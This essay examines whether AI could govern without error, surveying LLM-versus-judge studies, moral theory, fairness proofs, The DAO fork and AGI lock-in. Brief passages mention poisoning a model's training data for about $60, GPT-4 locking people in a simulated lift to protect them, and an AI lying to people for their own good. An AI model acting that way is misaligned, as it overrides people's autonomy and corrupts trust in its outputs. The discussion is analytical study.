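The American lawyer Philip Howard argues that governments have tried much too hard to close the gaps in their rules. In *Fixing the Sixties*, Howard (2016) says that American reformers of the 1960s wanted to prevent abuses of authority by removing the authority. He sums up their hope: "Clear rules would replace fallible human judgment." He says officials then lost the power to fix obvious problems and learned to blame the rules. One of his examples is the Volcker Rule, a banking regulation whose main principles would fit into a few paragraphs but whose final version has 950 pages. In *Bureaucracy vs. Democracy*, Howard (2019) adds a workplace safety rule that requires "natural or artificial" light in stairwells, although all light is one or the other.

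Howard's best evidence comes from Australia, which in the 1980s replaced about a thousand nursing home rules with 31 broad principles, such as providing a "homelike environment". He says the homes were markedly better within a year. The reform followed a series of scandals, though, which might have led to improvements under any rules. John and Valerie Braithwaite, whose research Howard cites, also found that Australian inspectors agreed with one another more than American inspectors who used hundreds of precise standards. Inspectors can't check that many standards carefully, so they have to choose which ones to concentrate on. Detailed rules can therefore give officials discretion that is harder to see.

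The main reply to Howard is that reformers had good reasons to distrust officials. He acknowledges that the new rules were a reaction to racism and other abuses by people in authority. Louisiana, for example, let voter registrars decide whether applicants had reasonably interpreted a passage from the constitution, and registrars used this power to keep black citizens from voting. The Supreme Court struck the test down in 1965. A precise rule, such as requiring proof of age and address, would have been much harder to abuse.

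Howard replies that officials with more freedom would still have to obey the law and answer to superiors and courts, and that abuse is easiest to deter when an identifiable person is responsible. But the American asylum judges were identifiable and applicants could appeal, and judges in the same court still differed enormously in how often they granted similar claims. Reviewing decisions one at a time does little to reveal such inconsistency. Howard accepts that some subjects, such as pollution limits, need detailed rules. His argument seems strongest where cases vary a lot and inspectors can see the results for themselves, and weakest where officials have an interest in whom they refuse.

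### Machines that can apply a standard

A language model could give every citizen individual advice, which is close to what Plato's visitor thought impossible. In 2017 the legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predicted that lawmakers would set broad goals and machines would turn them into specific instructions, such as a speed limit for one driver on one road in the rain. Cheaper interpretation would also change Kaplow's calculation. If a model could apply the "safe disposal" standard for $120 a case, the rule would save only $20 a case and need 24,000 cases to pay for itself. Models might also make rules cheaper to write, which would reduce the number of cases needed.

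These savings would be worth having only if models applied standards well. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had already tried on 31 US federal judges. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, which was strongly influenced by precedent. Law students showed the same pattern as GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model act more like the judges, but none worked.

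A Washington Post article, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, said the result shows either the judges' fallibility or their wisdom. The experiment can't show which. A judge who is lenient toward a sympathetic defendant may have noticed something the law doesn't account for, as Aristotle would want, or may simply like the defendant.

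In a second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes the case, in which a driver gives a friend a lift and the friend is hurt in an accident. The court had to decide which state's law applied. The researchers varied whether that decision depended on a rule or a standard, how sympathetic the parties were, and where the accident happened. GPT-5 followed the law every time. Posner said in an April 2026 lecture, covered by University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, that the judges were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal errors. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

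This is good evidence that a model can apply settled law more reliably than judges do, and a lot of government work is applying settled law. It is much weaker evidence about cases like the toy car, because nobody can score an answer as correct unless the law already determines it.

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with ordinary people and legal professionals, including judges, on cases where following the law conflicts with doing justice. The six experiments covered about 50,000 decisions. People balanced law and justice. The models mostly ignored justice when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to be just. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the parties made them a little less rigid. Aristotle's equity requires following the law in most cases and recognising the exceptions,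 so neither instruction would produce it. Newer models might do better.

The models were also much more consistent than people. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* reports the same for sentencing, where GPT, Gemini and Claude varied much less than 123 retired judges did in two fictional cases of rape and violence. That consistency would benefit defendants whose sentences now depend partly on which judge they get. But the study measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence, and if judges as a group are too harsh, a model that matches their average will be too harsh every time.

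### How the question is worded

A model that answers consistently when everyone asks the same question can still change its answer when someone rephrases it. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes, each with nine versions of the question. For example, they asked whether the policy covered John, and whether the model disagreed with the statement that it did. Of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, only nine produced the same verdict for all nine versions. The best model, GPT-4, gave the same verdict for at least eight versions in about half the disputes. Most of the other models were small or had little training beyond predicting text, so current models would probably be steadier. Some versions also contained double negatives, which confuse people too.

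A model's answer to a constitutional question can also depend on the method of interpretation it is given, and better models won't change that. Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus whether the US Constitution forbids all bans on abortion before a fetus could survive outside the womb. Both answered yes when given no method, and no when told to follow the text's original public meaning. They answered yes again when a longer version of that instruction explained that the original meaning is often unclear and that judges may then consider precedent and moral reasoning. This isn't necessarily a fault in the models, since a competent lawyer might also reach different conclusions by different methods, but somebody still has to choose the method. Coan and Surden call this the "law of conservation of judgment", because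 judgement removed from one stage of interpretation reappears at another.

More worryingly, both models reversed every answer when Coan and Surden presented standard counterarguments, so a litigant who had the last word could have won either side of the case. People might also try to influence a model before anyone consults it. A speaker quoted in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* cited research suggesting that someone could plant a false idea in a model's training data for as little as $60.

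### One reading among several

Models given the same principle may also interpret it differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 controlled an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let people come to harm. When told of a deadly virus outside, GPT-4 locked a couple in the lift to protect them. It later let them out, reasoning that keeping them there might do more harm. Courts have ways to limit such inconsistency, including appeals, precedents and records of what lawmakers intended. The researchers point out that AI training mostly lacks them. They got a panel of models to agree more often by rewriting vague principles and telling the models how to interpret them.

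*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) objects that agreement between models can hide a rule's ambiguity. The models tested by He and colleagues disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what would benefit humanity, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues think reasonable people would disagree too. If every model gave the same answer, several readings would still be defensible, but users would be less likely to notice them.

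In one American case, an insurer and a contractor disputed whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom consulted ChatGPT about the word's ordinary meaning, though the outcome didn't depend on it. Landscaping could mean making a garden look better or altering the ground for any purpose. If every court used a model that gave the second meaning, insurers would know how the word would be read and could write their next policies accordingly. That would be a real benefit, since for many rules a settled reading matters more than the best one. But in a case that did depend on the word, the model's reading would decide who paid for the injuries, and no one would have had to justify that reading.

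Posner would rather leave close calls to a person, even if the decision is no better than a coin toss, "so we can argue about it". He doubts that the reasons a model gives are what produced its decision. His research suggests that judges' published reasons are not always the real ones either, but a higher court can reject bad reasons whether or not the judge was sincere.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a more practical way to divide the work. A model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy, and if the verdicts differ, the case goes to the people responsible for the policy. Routine cases take little work and are decided consistently, while the disputed ones show where the wording needs attention. The method would miss cases like the trampoline if the model interpreted "landscaping" the same way under every paraphrase, so people who lose would still need a way to challenge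 a unanimous verdict.

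## Is there a correct answer for such a government to find?

A government can be wrong only if there is a correct answer. The law settled what each victim of Robodebt should have received, so a payslip could prove the government's mistake. Nothing comparable settles whether a town should build a library or a swimming pool. Perhaps one of them is the right choice and people find it hard to see which. Or perhaps the right choice is whichever one the townspeople make, in which case there would be no correct answer for a machine to find on their behalf.

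### Cakes, trials and bets

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls distinguished three ways a procedure can be related to a just result.

His example of perfect procedural justice is dividing a cake by a method like the one Harrington's two girls use. People know in advance that equal slices are fair, and they have a procedure that is sure to produce them.

A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. The right result is to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and who is guilty doesn't depend on the trial. But no rules of evidence produce that result every time. Suppose 800 of 1,000 defendants are guilty, and a court convicts 90% of the guilty and 5% of the innocent. It convicts 10 innocent people and frees 80 guilty ones. If a stricter standard of proof reduces these conviction rates to 70% and 1%, the court convicts only two innocent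 people but frees 240 guilty ones. Better evidence would reduce both errors, but some crimes leave little evidence.

In pure procedural justice, only the procedure makes a result fair. If two friends bet £10 on the toss of a fair coin, the loser has no complaint. If the winner had instead taken £10 from the loser's coat, both would have the same amounts of money as after the bet, but the result would be unfair. Rawls therefore insists that people must actually carry out the procedure. A distribution of money is not justified just because fair bets could have produced it.

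An infallible government needs every decision to be like dividing the cake, where a procedure can guarantee the right result. If decisions are like trials, a machine can make fewer mistakes than officials do, but it can't be guaranteed to make none. And if the library is the right choice only because the townspeople chose it in a fair vote, a machine that skips the vote removes what made the choice right. Predicting the vote perfectly wouldn't help, just as it doesn't help the thief that the coin might have landed the same way. Hidalgo's software delegates might avoid this problem, because each citizen would choose to use one, and that choice would be part of the procedure.

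Rawls thought that no political system could guarantee just laws, so even the best constitution, like a trial, can produce a wrong result. But he also thought that justice often leaves a range of acceptable policies, and that within this range the right policy is whichever one a just legislature enacts. On this view, a machine could usefully detect a law outside the range, such as one that took the vote from a minority, but there would be no correct answer about the swimming pool for it to find before the legislature decided.

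### Facts, agreements and customs

Philosophers disagree about what makes a moral judgement correct, and their answers favour different designs.

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. *Against Coercion* (2026) compares this to mathematics, where a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who reason correctly will all reach the same result. A realist might build the best possible moral investigator and do what it recommends. But there is no agreed way to check a moral discovery, as there is for a mathematical proof, which can be checked line by line. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) cites a warning by Klincewicz and Frank that a machine built as a "moral microscope" may mistake bias for moral fact. A machine could also know the moral facts and not care about them. Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) defends a form of realism that allows for this. It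 uses the example of David Hume's "sensible knave", who can agree that cheating is unjust and still see no reason to stop.

Constructivists believe that correct moral principles are the ones people would reach by a suitable process of reasoning or agreement. Rawls's principles of justice, for example, are the ones people would choose if they didn't know their own wealth, talents or religion. A machine could in principle work out alone what people would choose, but it should only inform their discussion if correct principles require actual agreement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* notes that Rawls later saw reasonable disagreement about religion and philosophy as effectively permanent. That would make it harder for a machine to find reasons that everybody could accept.

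Relativists believe that moral judgements are correct only relative to a society's norms. They might favour many local governments, each applying its own community's norms. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) takes a related view, rejecting the idea of a hidden goal for all humanity in favour of each culture's "thick and particularistic morality". One difficulty is deciding whose norms count when, say, a village's elders and their daughters disagree about arranged marriage. Another is that, if relativism is true, a machine that faithfully applied a slave-owning society's norms would be making no mistake.

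More capable AI may not settle the disagreement. *The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis* (2025) considers what would follow if an AI found patterns common to many moral codes. A realist could interpret them as evidence of moral facts, and a constructivist as conditions that any reasonable discussion must meet. They might also just be regularities in how humans think.

### An ideal judge

Some philosophers define the right answer as the one an ideal judge would give, which sounds a lot like a specification for an artificial ruler. Firth (1951), in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, imagined an observer who knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine them all at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Roughly, an act is right if this observer would approve of it. The observer can't start with knowledge of moral facts, because that would make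 the definition circular.

One objection is that nobody knows what such an observer would approve of. *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006) replies that we can predict that an ideal observer would condemn torture, just as we can predict a bat's behaviour without having its sonar. We can improve our predictions by gathering facts, letting other people point out our biases, and studying exceptionally good people. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it doesn't help a designer much, because the easiest verdicts to predict are those that most people already accept. Firth's list also doesn't guarantee that two ideal observers would agree about closing a small rural hospital.

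Railton starts with what is good for one person. Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill, craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with full information and perfect reasoning. On Railton's account, what is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want if he were in Lonnie's position, which is clear fluids. Another dehydrated traveller, Tad, drinks clear fluids and feels better, so what is good for a person can help explain what happens to them. Railton then builds an account of moral rightness from people's interests, counting everyone's equally.

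This works well for drinks, but governments also make decisions that shape whole lives, such as whether the children of nomadic herders must go to boarding school. Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) questions whether anyone could be fully informed about such a choice. An adviser would need to know what each life is like from the inside. If the adviser tries city life first, they can't then experience herding as someone who has never seen a city. If the adviser forgets each life before trying the next and recovers all the memories at the end, the herder and the city dweller may have reached opposite verdicts, and it isn't clear which should count. *Against utilitarianism*, a post that sets out this argument, replies that it works only against a judge who must never err. That seems right, but a designer who accepts this reply has given up on infallibility.

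Connie Rosati made a similar objection in 1995 and added another, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. Suppose someone without empathy upsets friends by listing the friends' faults. A fully informed adviser would need empathy to understand the friends' discomfort, and would then care about it. But the person may see no reason to follow the advice of someone with such different concerns. Norlin thinks Rosati doesn't quite prove that a fully informed adviser is impossible, and suggests requiring the adviser to have only as much knowledge as the person is capable of having.

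The adviser also needs standards for giving advice. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an adviser who wants a life of leisure for himself and hard work for his less informed self. His preference wouldn't show that hard work is good for the less informed self. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because being benevolent means promoting someone's well-being, which is what the theory is trying to define. A designer who tells a machine to advise citizens "for their own good" has the same problem.

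David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks our desires determine what is good for us would idealise those desires. A flat battery in a watch matters only because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. Improving the judge likewise seems to assume that there is already a correct answer to find. Sobel (2009) replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that people cleanse their palates between ice creams to find out what each flavour is really like, and can do so without believing that one flavour is objectively best. This reply justifies giving the judge more information. It does less to justify making the judge kinder or more impartial, and a good ruler would surely need to be both.

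### What humanity would want if it knew more

The most ambitious proposal of this kind, in Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), applies to everyone at once. Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, asked what a superintelligent AI should do if somebody built one that reliably pursued its goal. He didn't want the programmers to write down their own moral principles, because they would probably get some wrong. He proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and then do that.

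His basic example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instructions but wouldn't help him, because what he really wants is the diamond. The full procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The AI models each living person's mind in enough detail to predict how that person's wishes would change.
2. It estimates what each person would want with more knowledge, with more time and ability to think, and as the kind of person they wish they were. It also allows for what people would learn from living longer together.
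3. It judges how far to trust each estimate. It trusts a wish less if the wish is unpredictable, contradicts itself, or would be hard to explain to the person as they are today.
4. It looks for wishes that many people would hold strongly and few would strongly oppose.
5. It acts on those wishes and leaves other matters open. People's extrapolated wishes can also replace the whole procedure with something better.

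Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%, so agreement doesn't mean a majority. For example, if the 10% held their preference seven times as strongly, the totals would be 70 to 60. Yudkowsky gives no such formula, and anyone who wrote one would have to compare the strength of different people's preferences. Using only rankings would avoid that comparison but run into Arrow's theorem.

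It should also be easier to stop something than to start it. If our distant future selves would probably love cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't make everybody eat it, but it should probably stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should shut down safely. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not coherently want anything.

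Two days after writing the essay, he decided that his rules about agreement could make it too hard to replace a bad first version. He added that he might scrap the whole idea within a year. He also worried that 80% of people might turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation, and might vote to disenfranchise the rest. A bill of rights could prevent this, but he refused to write one because, if he listed ten rights, "I would get at least three Wrong". He suggested that a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, might look at the predicted outcome and say only yes or no. The plan for escaping human fallibility might then depend on one fallible person, who might reject a good future for being strange, as somebody from 1800 might be horrified by our world.

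The designers must decide whose wishes to extrapolate before the procedure can run. Yudkowsky would include all living people and let their extrapolated wishes decide whether chimpanzees should count. But a vote among humans alone may go differently from one that already includes chimpanzees. Infants are a problem too, because a six-month-old has no wish to grow into an ordinary adult, and an AI that followed only the infant's extrapolated wishes might produce a very strange being. Yudkowsky concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He defends it by saying that if terrorists were building such an AI and sincerely wanted to avoid mistakes, he would advise them to include everybody and extrapolate, and he thinks they would have to give him the same advice.

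This is a good argument for including everybody, but it doesn't settle how to improve them. Somebody who becomes more compassionate before studying history may draw different lessons from it than somebody who studies history first. Railton also called it a big "if" whether the order of learning matters. Yudkowsky expects that different starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard, and he would accept any of them that made the world a nice place to live.

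*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) objects that the proposal treats deep disagreements about values as mistakes that better thinking would correct. Some of these disagreements probably are mistakes. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) points out that many values depend on others. If Miriam gets a flu shot, she presumably wants it because she wants to avoid flu. If she refused the shot because she wrongly thought it caused flu, better information would change her mind. But it might not change the mind of somebody who refused on religious grounds.

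### Two kinds of fairness

Values sometimes conflict as a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a court uses a tool to estimate the chance that a defendant will be arrested again if released. Two groups of 100 defendants each have rearrest rates of 50% and 30%, and the tool gives every defendant a score of either 60% or 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 60% | 75 people, of whom 45 would be rearrested | 25 people, of whom 15 would be rearrested |
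| Scored 20% | 25 people, of whom 5 would be rearrested | 75 people, of whom 15 would be rearrested |
| High scores among people who would not be rearrested | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Low scores among people who would be rearrested | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The scores are calibrated, so in each group, exactly 60% of the people who score 60% would be rearrested. But among people who would not be rearrested, those in group A are about four times as likely to get a high score as those in group B.

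An American dispute over a risk tool called COMPAS was about this. Critics showed that the tool wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants, and defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that no method can fully meet three conditions at once except in special cases: scores are calibrated within each group, people who would not be rearrested have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who would be. The first condition is the defenders' standard, and the other two are a more general version of the equal error rates the critics wanted.

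To see why, let p be a group's rearrest rate, x the average score of those who would not be rearrested, and y the average score of those who would. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p, so (1 − p)x + py = p, which gives x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p). If two groups have different values of p but the same x and y, this equation can hold for both only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means the tool predicts perfectly. The only other way to meet all three conditions is for the groups to have the same rearrest rate.

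The court could equalise the error rates by abandoning equal treatment of equal risks. If it had planned to jail everyone who scored 60%, it would have to release about 24% of those in group A, chosen at random, and jail about 36% of the people in group B who scored only 20%. Both groups would have the same error rates, but a low-risk person could go to jail for belonging to group B.

Better prediction makes the conflict smaller. If the two possible scores were 95% and 5%, the gap in wrongly high scores would fall from 46 percentage points to 3, and the gap in wrongly low scores from 40 to 7. Real bail tools are far less accurate. The proof applies to scores produced by any method, so a judge who estimates risks by intuition faces the same conflict, but may never notice it because nobody has put the estimates in a table.

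### Deciding without knowing the answer

A defender of artificial government could reply that officials don't know the correct theory of ethics either, yet they still make decisions. If a machine is equally uncertain about values but knows more about the facts, it could govern better than they do. This reply is sound, but it shows only that a machine could make fewer mistakes, not that it would make none. It is also weak where a result is right because the people themselves chose it.

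Philosophers have proposed several ways to act under moral uncertainty. One is to give each moral view a probability and choose the option with the best expected value. Suppose a government is 60% confident that only total benefit matters, and 40% confident that forcing people from their homes is seriously wrong. It is considering a railway that would require demolishing 50 houses.

| Option | Value if only total benefit matters | Value if forcing people out is seriously wrong | Expected value |
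|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route, forcing owners to sell | 10 | −20 | −2.0 |
| Longer route, buying only from willing sellers | 8 | 6 | 7.2 |
| No railway | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |

If the government followed only the view it thought more likely, it would demolish the houses. If it weighed both views, it would choose the longer route, which seems sensible. But that result depends on using a common scale for two theories that don't share one. If the numbers in the third column were a tenth as large, the direct route would score higher, 5.2 to 5.04. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have suggested instead an imaginary parliament in which each moral view has seats in proportion to its probability and the delegates bargain. They might settle on the longer route without comparing scales, but someone would still have to decide how many seats each view gets.

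*Position* (2026) proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which are useful for almost any goal, and leaves the rest to people's differing values. The standard would forbid an AI to lie, whereas an AI that followed humanity's extrapolated wishes might lie to people for their own good if it concluded that wiser people would approve. It also seems much easier to check whether an AI meets this standard than whether it follows those wishes. But the standard isn't enough for good government, since a competent tyrant could announce cruel laws honestly and enforce them predictably.

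*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) recommends treating values as provisional and consulting several of them before committing to a trade-off. This gives a government a reason to prefer decisions it can reverse. If the town regrets building the library, it can use the building for something else, but people whose houses were demolished for the railway can't move back into them.

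## Who would design, check and amend it?

A government can reverse a mistake only if somebody notices it and has the power to act. If a machine makes the decisions, people might watch the machine, but they are as fallible as the officials it replaced, so somebody would have to watch them too.

### A master who needs a master

Kant, in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View*, calls this the hardest problem for the human race and the last it will solve. As reasonable beings, people want a law that limits everyone's freedom, but each is tempted to exempt himself. They therefore need a master who can force them to obey. The master must also be human, so he has the same temptation and needs a master too. Electing several masters doesn't help, because each will abuse his freedom if nobody stands above him. The highest master would have to be "just in himself, and yet a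 man". Kant concludes that a complete solution is impossible, because nobody can build anything perfectly straight from wood as crooked as that from which people are made.

Kant thinks people can get closer to a solution, but they would need a correct idea of a constitution, long experience and, above all, the good will to accept it. In the same essay, he compares people to trees, which grow crooked when they stand alone but tall and straight in a forest, where they compete for light. This is close to Madison's hope that ambition would counteract ambition, and it suggests that a government can be less flawed than the people in it.

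In a footnote to his remark about crooked wood, Kant says that we don't know how things are for the inhabitants of other planets. Each of them might fulfil its destiny in a single life, whereas among humans only the species can hope to. An artificial ruler would not be human either, but people would still choose its aims, training and the tests it had to pass.

### Guarding the guardians

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that a husband set over his wife. Hurwicz (2007) took up the question in his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* Economists who design mechanisms often look for a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. Some had claimed that such an arrangement enforces itself. Hurwicz disagrees with this claim because it covers only legal moves. In Harrington's example, one girl cuts a cake and the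 other chooses a piece first. The girl who cuts can't do better than cut evenly, unless she runs off with the cake. Hurwicz's "true game" includes such illegal moves, and somebody has to make them unattractive.

Suppose a building inspector can take a bribe of $3,000, and would lose $20,000 in future earnings if caught. The bribe is worth taking only if the chance of getting caught is below 15% (3,000 / 20,000). A supervisor could raise the chance above that, but the inspector can offer the supervisor half the bribe, and then somebody has to watch the supervisor. If every supervisor needs another supervisor, enforcement seems to require an infinite number of them.

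Hurwicz gives several reasons why the regress usually ends. The first, which he calls "perhaps least important", is that some penalties are mechanical, like the devices that slash the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit. He puts more weight on "intervenors", people whose own ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power or public respect to discourage it in others. He thinks such people are rare but do exist. Voters can also end the regress, because police corruption harms them and they can remove the politicians who supervise the police.

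Even selfish officials may help check other officials. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to their own. Senior judicial officials then set up a sting operation that led to arrests. The operation advanced their careers and protected them from blame, so they didn't need to be unusually honest to run it. Guards can also watch one another in a circle. The first guards the treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first watches the third.

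The circle fails if the three guards agree to share the treasure. Voters are harder to bribe because there are so many of them, but they can punish only what they find out about. Hurwicz accepts that some rules can't be enforced in some societies, and gives Prohibition in the United States as an example. His answer is still fairly reassuring about ordinary government, but less so about a government without people, because it relies mostly on voters, honest judges and ambitious prosecutors. A design without any of them would have to rely on something like the tyre-slashing device, and somebody would still have to install it and decide which exit was the wrong one.

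### Reforms that need the institution they are meant to fix

*Incomplete Designs* (Reich 2016) describes a similar problem in legal reform. When an institution decides badly, reformers write rules to improve or bypass its decisions. But the rules usually can't work without further decisions, which the same institution often has to make. The US Supreme Court, for example, has tried to keep judges out of political disputes with doctrines about which cases they may hear. Judges have to apply those doctrines, and many people suspect them of doing so to get their preferred results.

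Reich finds that such gaps commonly arise when a rule uses a vague standard, covers only some of the institutions involved, or sets a task without saying how to organise it. To follow an order to hand over evidence that helps the defence, each prosecutors' office has to train its staff and set up a system for reviewing files. An international treaty requires countries to give arrested foreigners rights such as contact with their consulate. In the United States, much of that work falls to individual states, which bear the cost and get almost none of the benefit when other countries treat Americans well, and some states have not done it properly.

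In the worst case the problem is circular, as when a new legislature has to adopt fair rules of debate before it has any fair rules for debating them. Reich distinguishes leverage designs, which need only a little of the quality they are supposed to produce, from echo designs, which need more of it than they will produce. An official who uses a little information to set up a system for collecting much more is using leverage. A constitutional convention is an echo design, because its members must be unusually fair and representative to write rules that will make later politicians moderately so.

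Designers could probably make an artificial government much more able than themselves, just as programmers have built chess programs that easily beat them. Making it fairer would be harder. If a ruling party chooses what the machine values and whose interests it counts, greater ability will only help the machine carry out that party's choices more effectively.

Reich is cautiously optimistic about ordinary reforms. A designer can give the remaining decisions to a more suitable body, bring in outsiders, or require long debate and large majorities while the rules are being written. Sometimes a simple rule leaves nothing important to decide. Reich sets aside the question of whether the designer is competent, because anyone who asks it must then ask whether they are competent to judge, and so on. That is sensible when a legislature is reforming an agency and can try again next year, but less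 so when the design is supposed to replace the legislature, because there may be no chance to try again.

### The vote to rewrite The DAO

If people can change the design, they still govern through it, because a majority that dislikes the machine's tax policy can change the machine. If they can't, its mistakes will stay, because entrenchment, which means making a rule hard or impossible for later decision-makers to change, protects bad rules as much as good ones.

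In 2016 thousands of people had to choose between the two sides of this dilemma. A company called Slock.it had created The DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly and that nobody is supposed to alter. People bought tokens in the fund with ether, Ethereum's currency, and voted on which projects to finance. Programs then made the payments. *Now the Code Runs Itself* (Reijers, Wuisman and colleagues, 2018) reports that the fund raised the equivalent of $150 million in 28 days. Under its terms, the code overrode any description of it in words.

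The code contained a mistake, which Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) compares to a cash machine that checks your balance, hands over the money and only then deducts it. Suppose an account holds 100 ether. The attacker's program withdraws 100 and, as soon as the payment arrives, requests another 100. The fund's code hasn't yet reached the line that reduces the balance, so the balance is still 100 and the code pays again. After 30 payments, the attacker has taken 3,000 ether.

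In June 2016 someone used this flaw to move 3.6 million ether (about 30% of the fund, worth roughly $55 million) into a separate fund. The DAO had a procedure for upgrading its code, but no way to recover stolen money and no rule about who could decide what to do in an emergency. In an open letter, a person claiming to be the attacker argued that the code was the contract and had allowed the withdrawals. The letter's authenticity is disputed, but its argument was a fair reading of the fund's terms.

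Some users wanted to do nothing, while others wanted to change Ethereum's software so that the ledger would show the money in a new account, from which investors could reclaim it. The software had changed before, but only for planned or technical reasons. Opponents said if users could rewrite the ledger once because they disliked a result, nobody could rely on it again. They also called the plan a bailout, since some of the developers had invested in The DAO.

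The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, said it had no right to decide. Wilcke (2016) wrote on its behalf in *To fork or not to fork* that "no decision is the right one" and that a poll of ether holders would set the default in one of the main versions of the software. Each ether counted as one vote, so somebody with 10,000 ether could outvote 9,000 people with one each. Bitcoin Magazine objected that voting closed in less than 24 hours and that the Foundation had publicised it only through a blog post, Twitter and Reddit. The vote went in favour of the change.

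The change took effect on 20 July. Buterin (2016) reports in *Hard Fork Completed* that an "irregular state change" moved about 12 million ether into a recovery account and that roughly 85% of miners, whose computers add new entries to the ledger, were using the new version. Investors could reclaim one ether for every 100 tokens.

A minority refused to switch and kept the old ledger, where the theft had not been reversed, calling it Ethereum Classic. Their history of the split says that Ethereum had advertised itself as a place for unstoppable applications, and calls the poll "highly questionable". Six days after the change, Buterin (2016), in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, announced that the Foundation would put its resources into the new chain but did not object to others running the old code. The attacker kept most of the stolen coins on the old chain, though Fortune (2016) reported in September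 that the coins had lost much of their value.

Reijers and colleagues compare the episode to an early twentieth-century dispute between the jurists Hans Kelsen and Carl Schmitt. Kelsen described law as a system of rules whose authority doesn't depend on any ruler's will. Schmitt, who later supported the Nazis, mocked the idea of a legal machine that "runs by itself". He argued that an emergency reveals the real sovereign, because somebody has to decide that the normal rules no longer apply. Reijers and colleagues reject Schmitt's politics but think his criticism applies to The DAO. Developers, miners, currency exchanges and large investors gained influence when the code didn't cover the situation.

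The DAO supports part of Schmitt's argument. Leaving emergency powers out of a design doesn't abolish them, and may leave them to whoever is best placed to act. But these powers need not be unlimited. As Reijers and colleagues point out, a constitution can set out in advance who may declare an emergency, what they may do and when it must end. Some newer blockchains also include a procedure for changing their own rules, even the rules about amendment. In Tezos, holders of the currency vote on such changes, so they govern it openly.

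Ethereum's users could also split the chain in two when they disagreed, an option most citizens lack. A ledger is easy to copy, and everyone who owned ether before the split owned it on both chains afterwards. A country divided over its artificial government couldn't give each side a copy of the same houses, rivers and army.

### A government that could last for millions of years

Human institutions are hard to entrench completely, because the people who run them die and their successors have other ideas. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person) could remove this limit. An institution staffed by such systems could preserve a detailed set of values and pursue them for millions of years, or perhaps trillions.

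Preserving the information is the easy part. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has a 1% chance of being corrupted in a year, independently of the others. If the institution keeps three copies and corrects them each year to match the majority, the chance of losing the right digit that year falls to about 0.03%. With nine copies, it is about one in 80 million. Keeping the copies in different places would also protect the information from local disasters.

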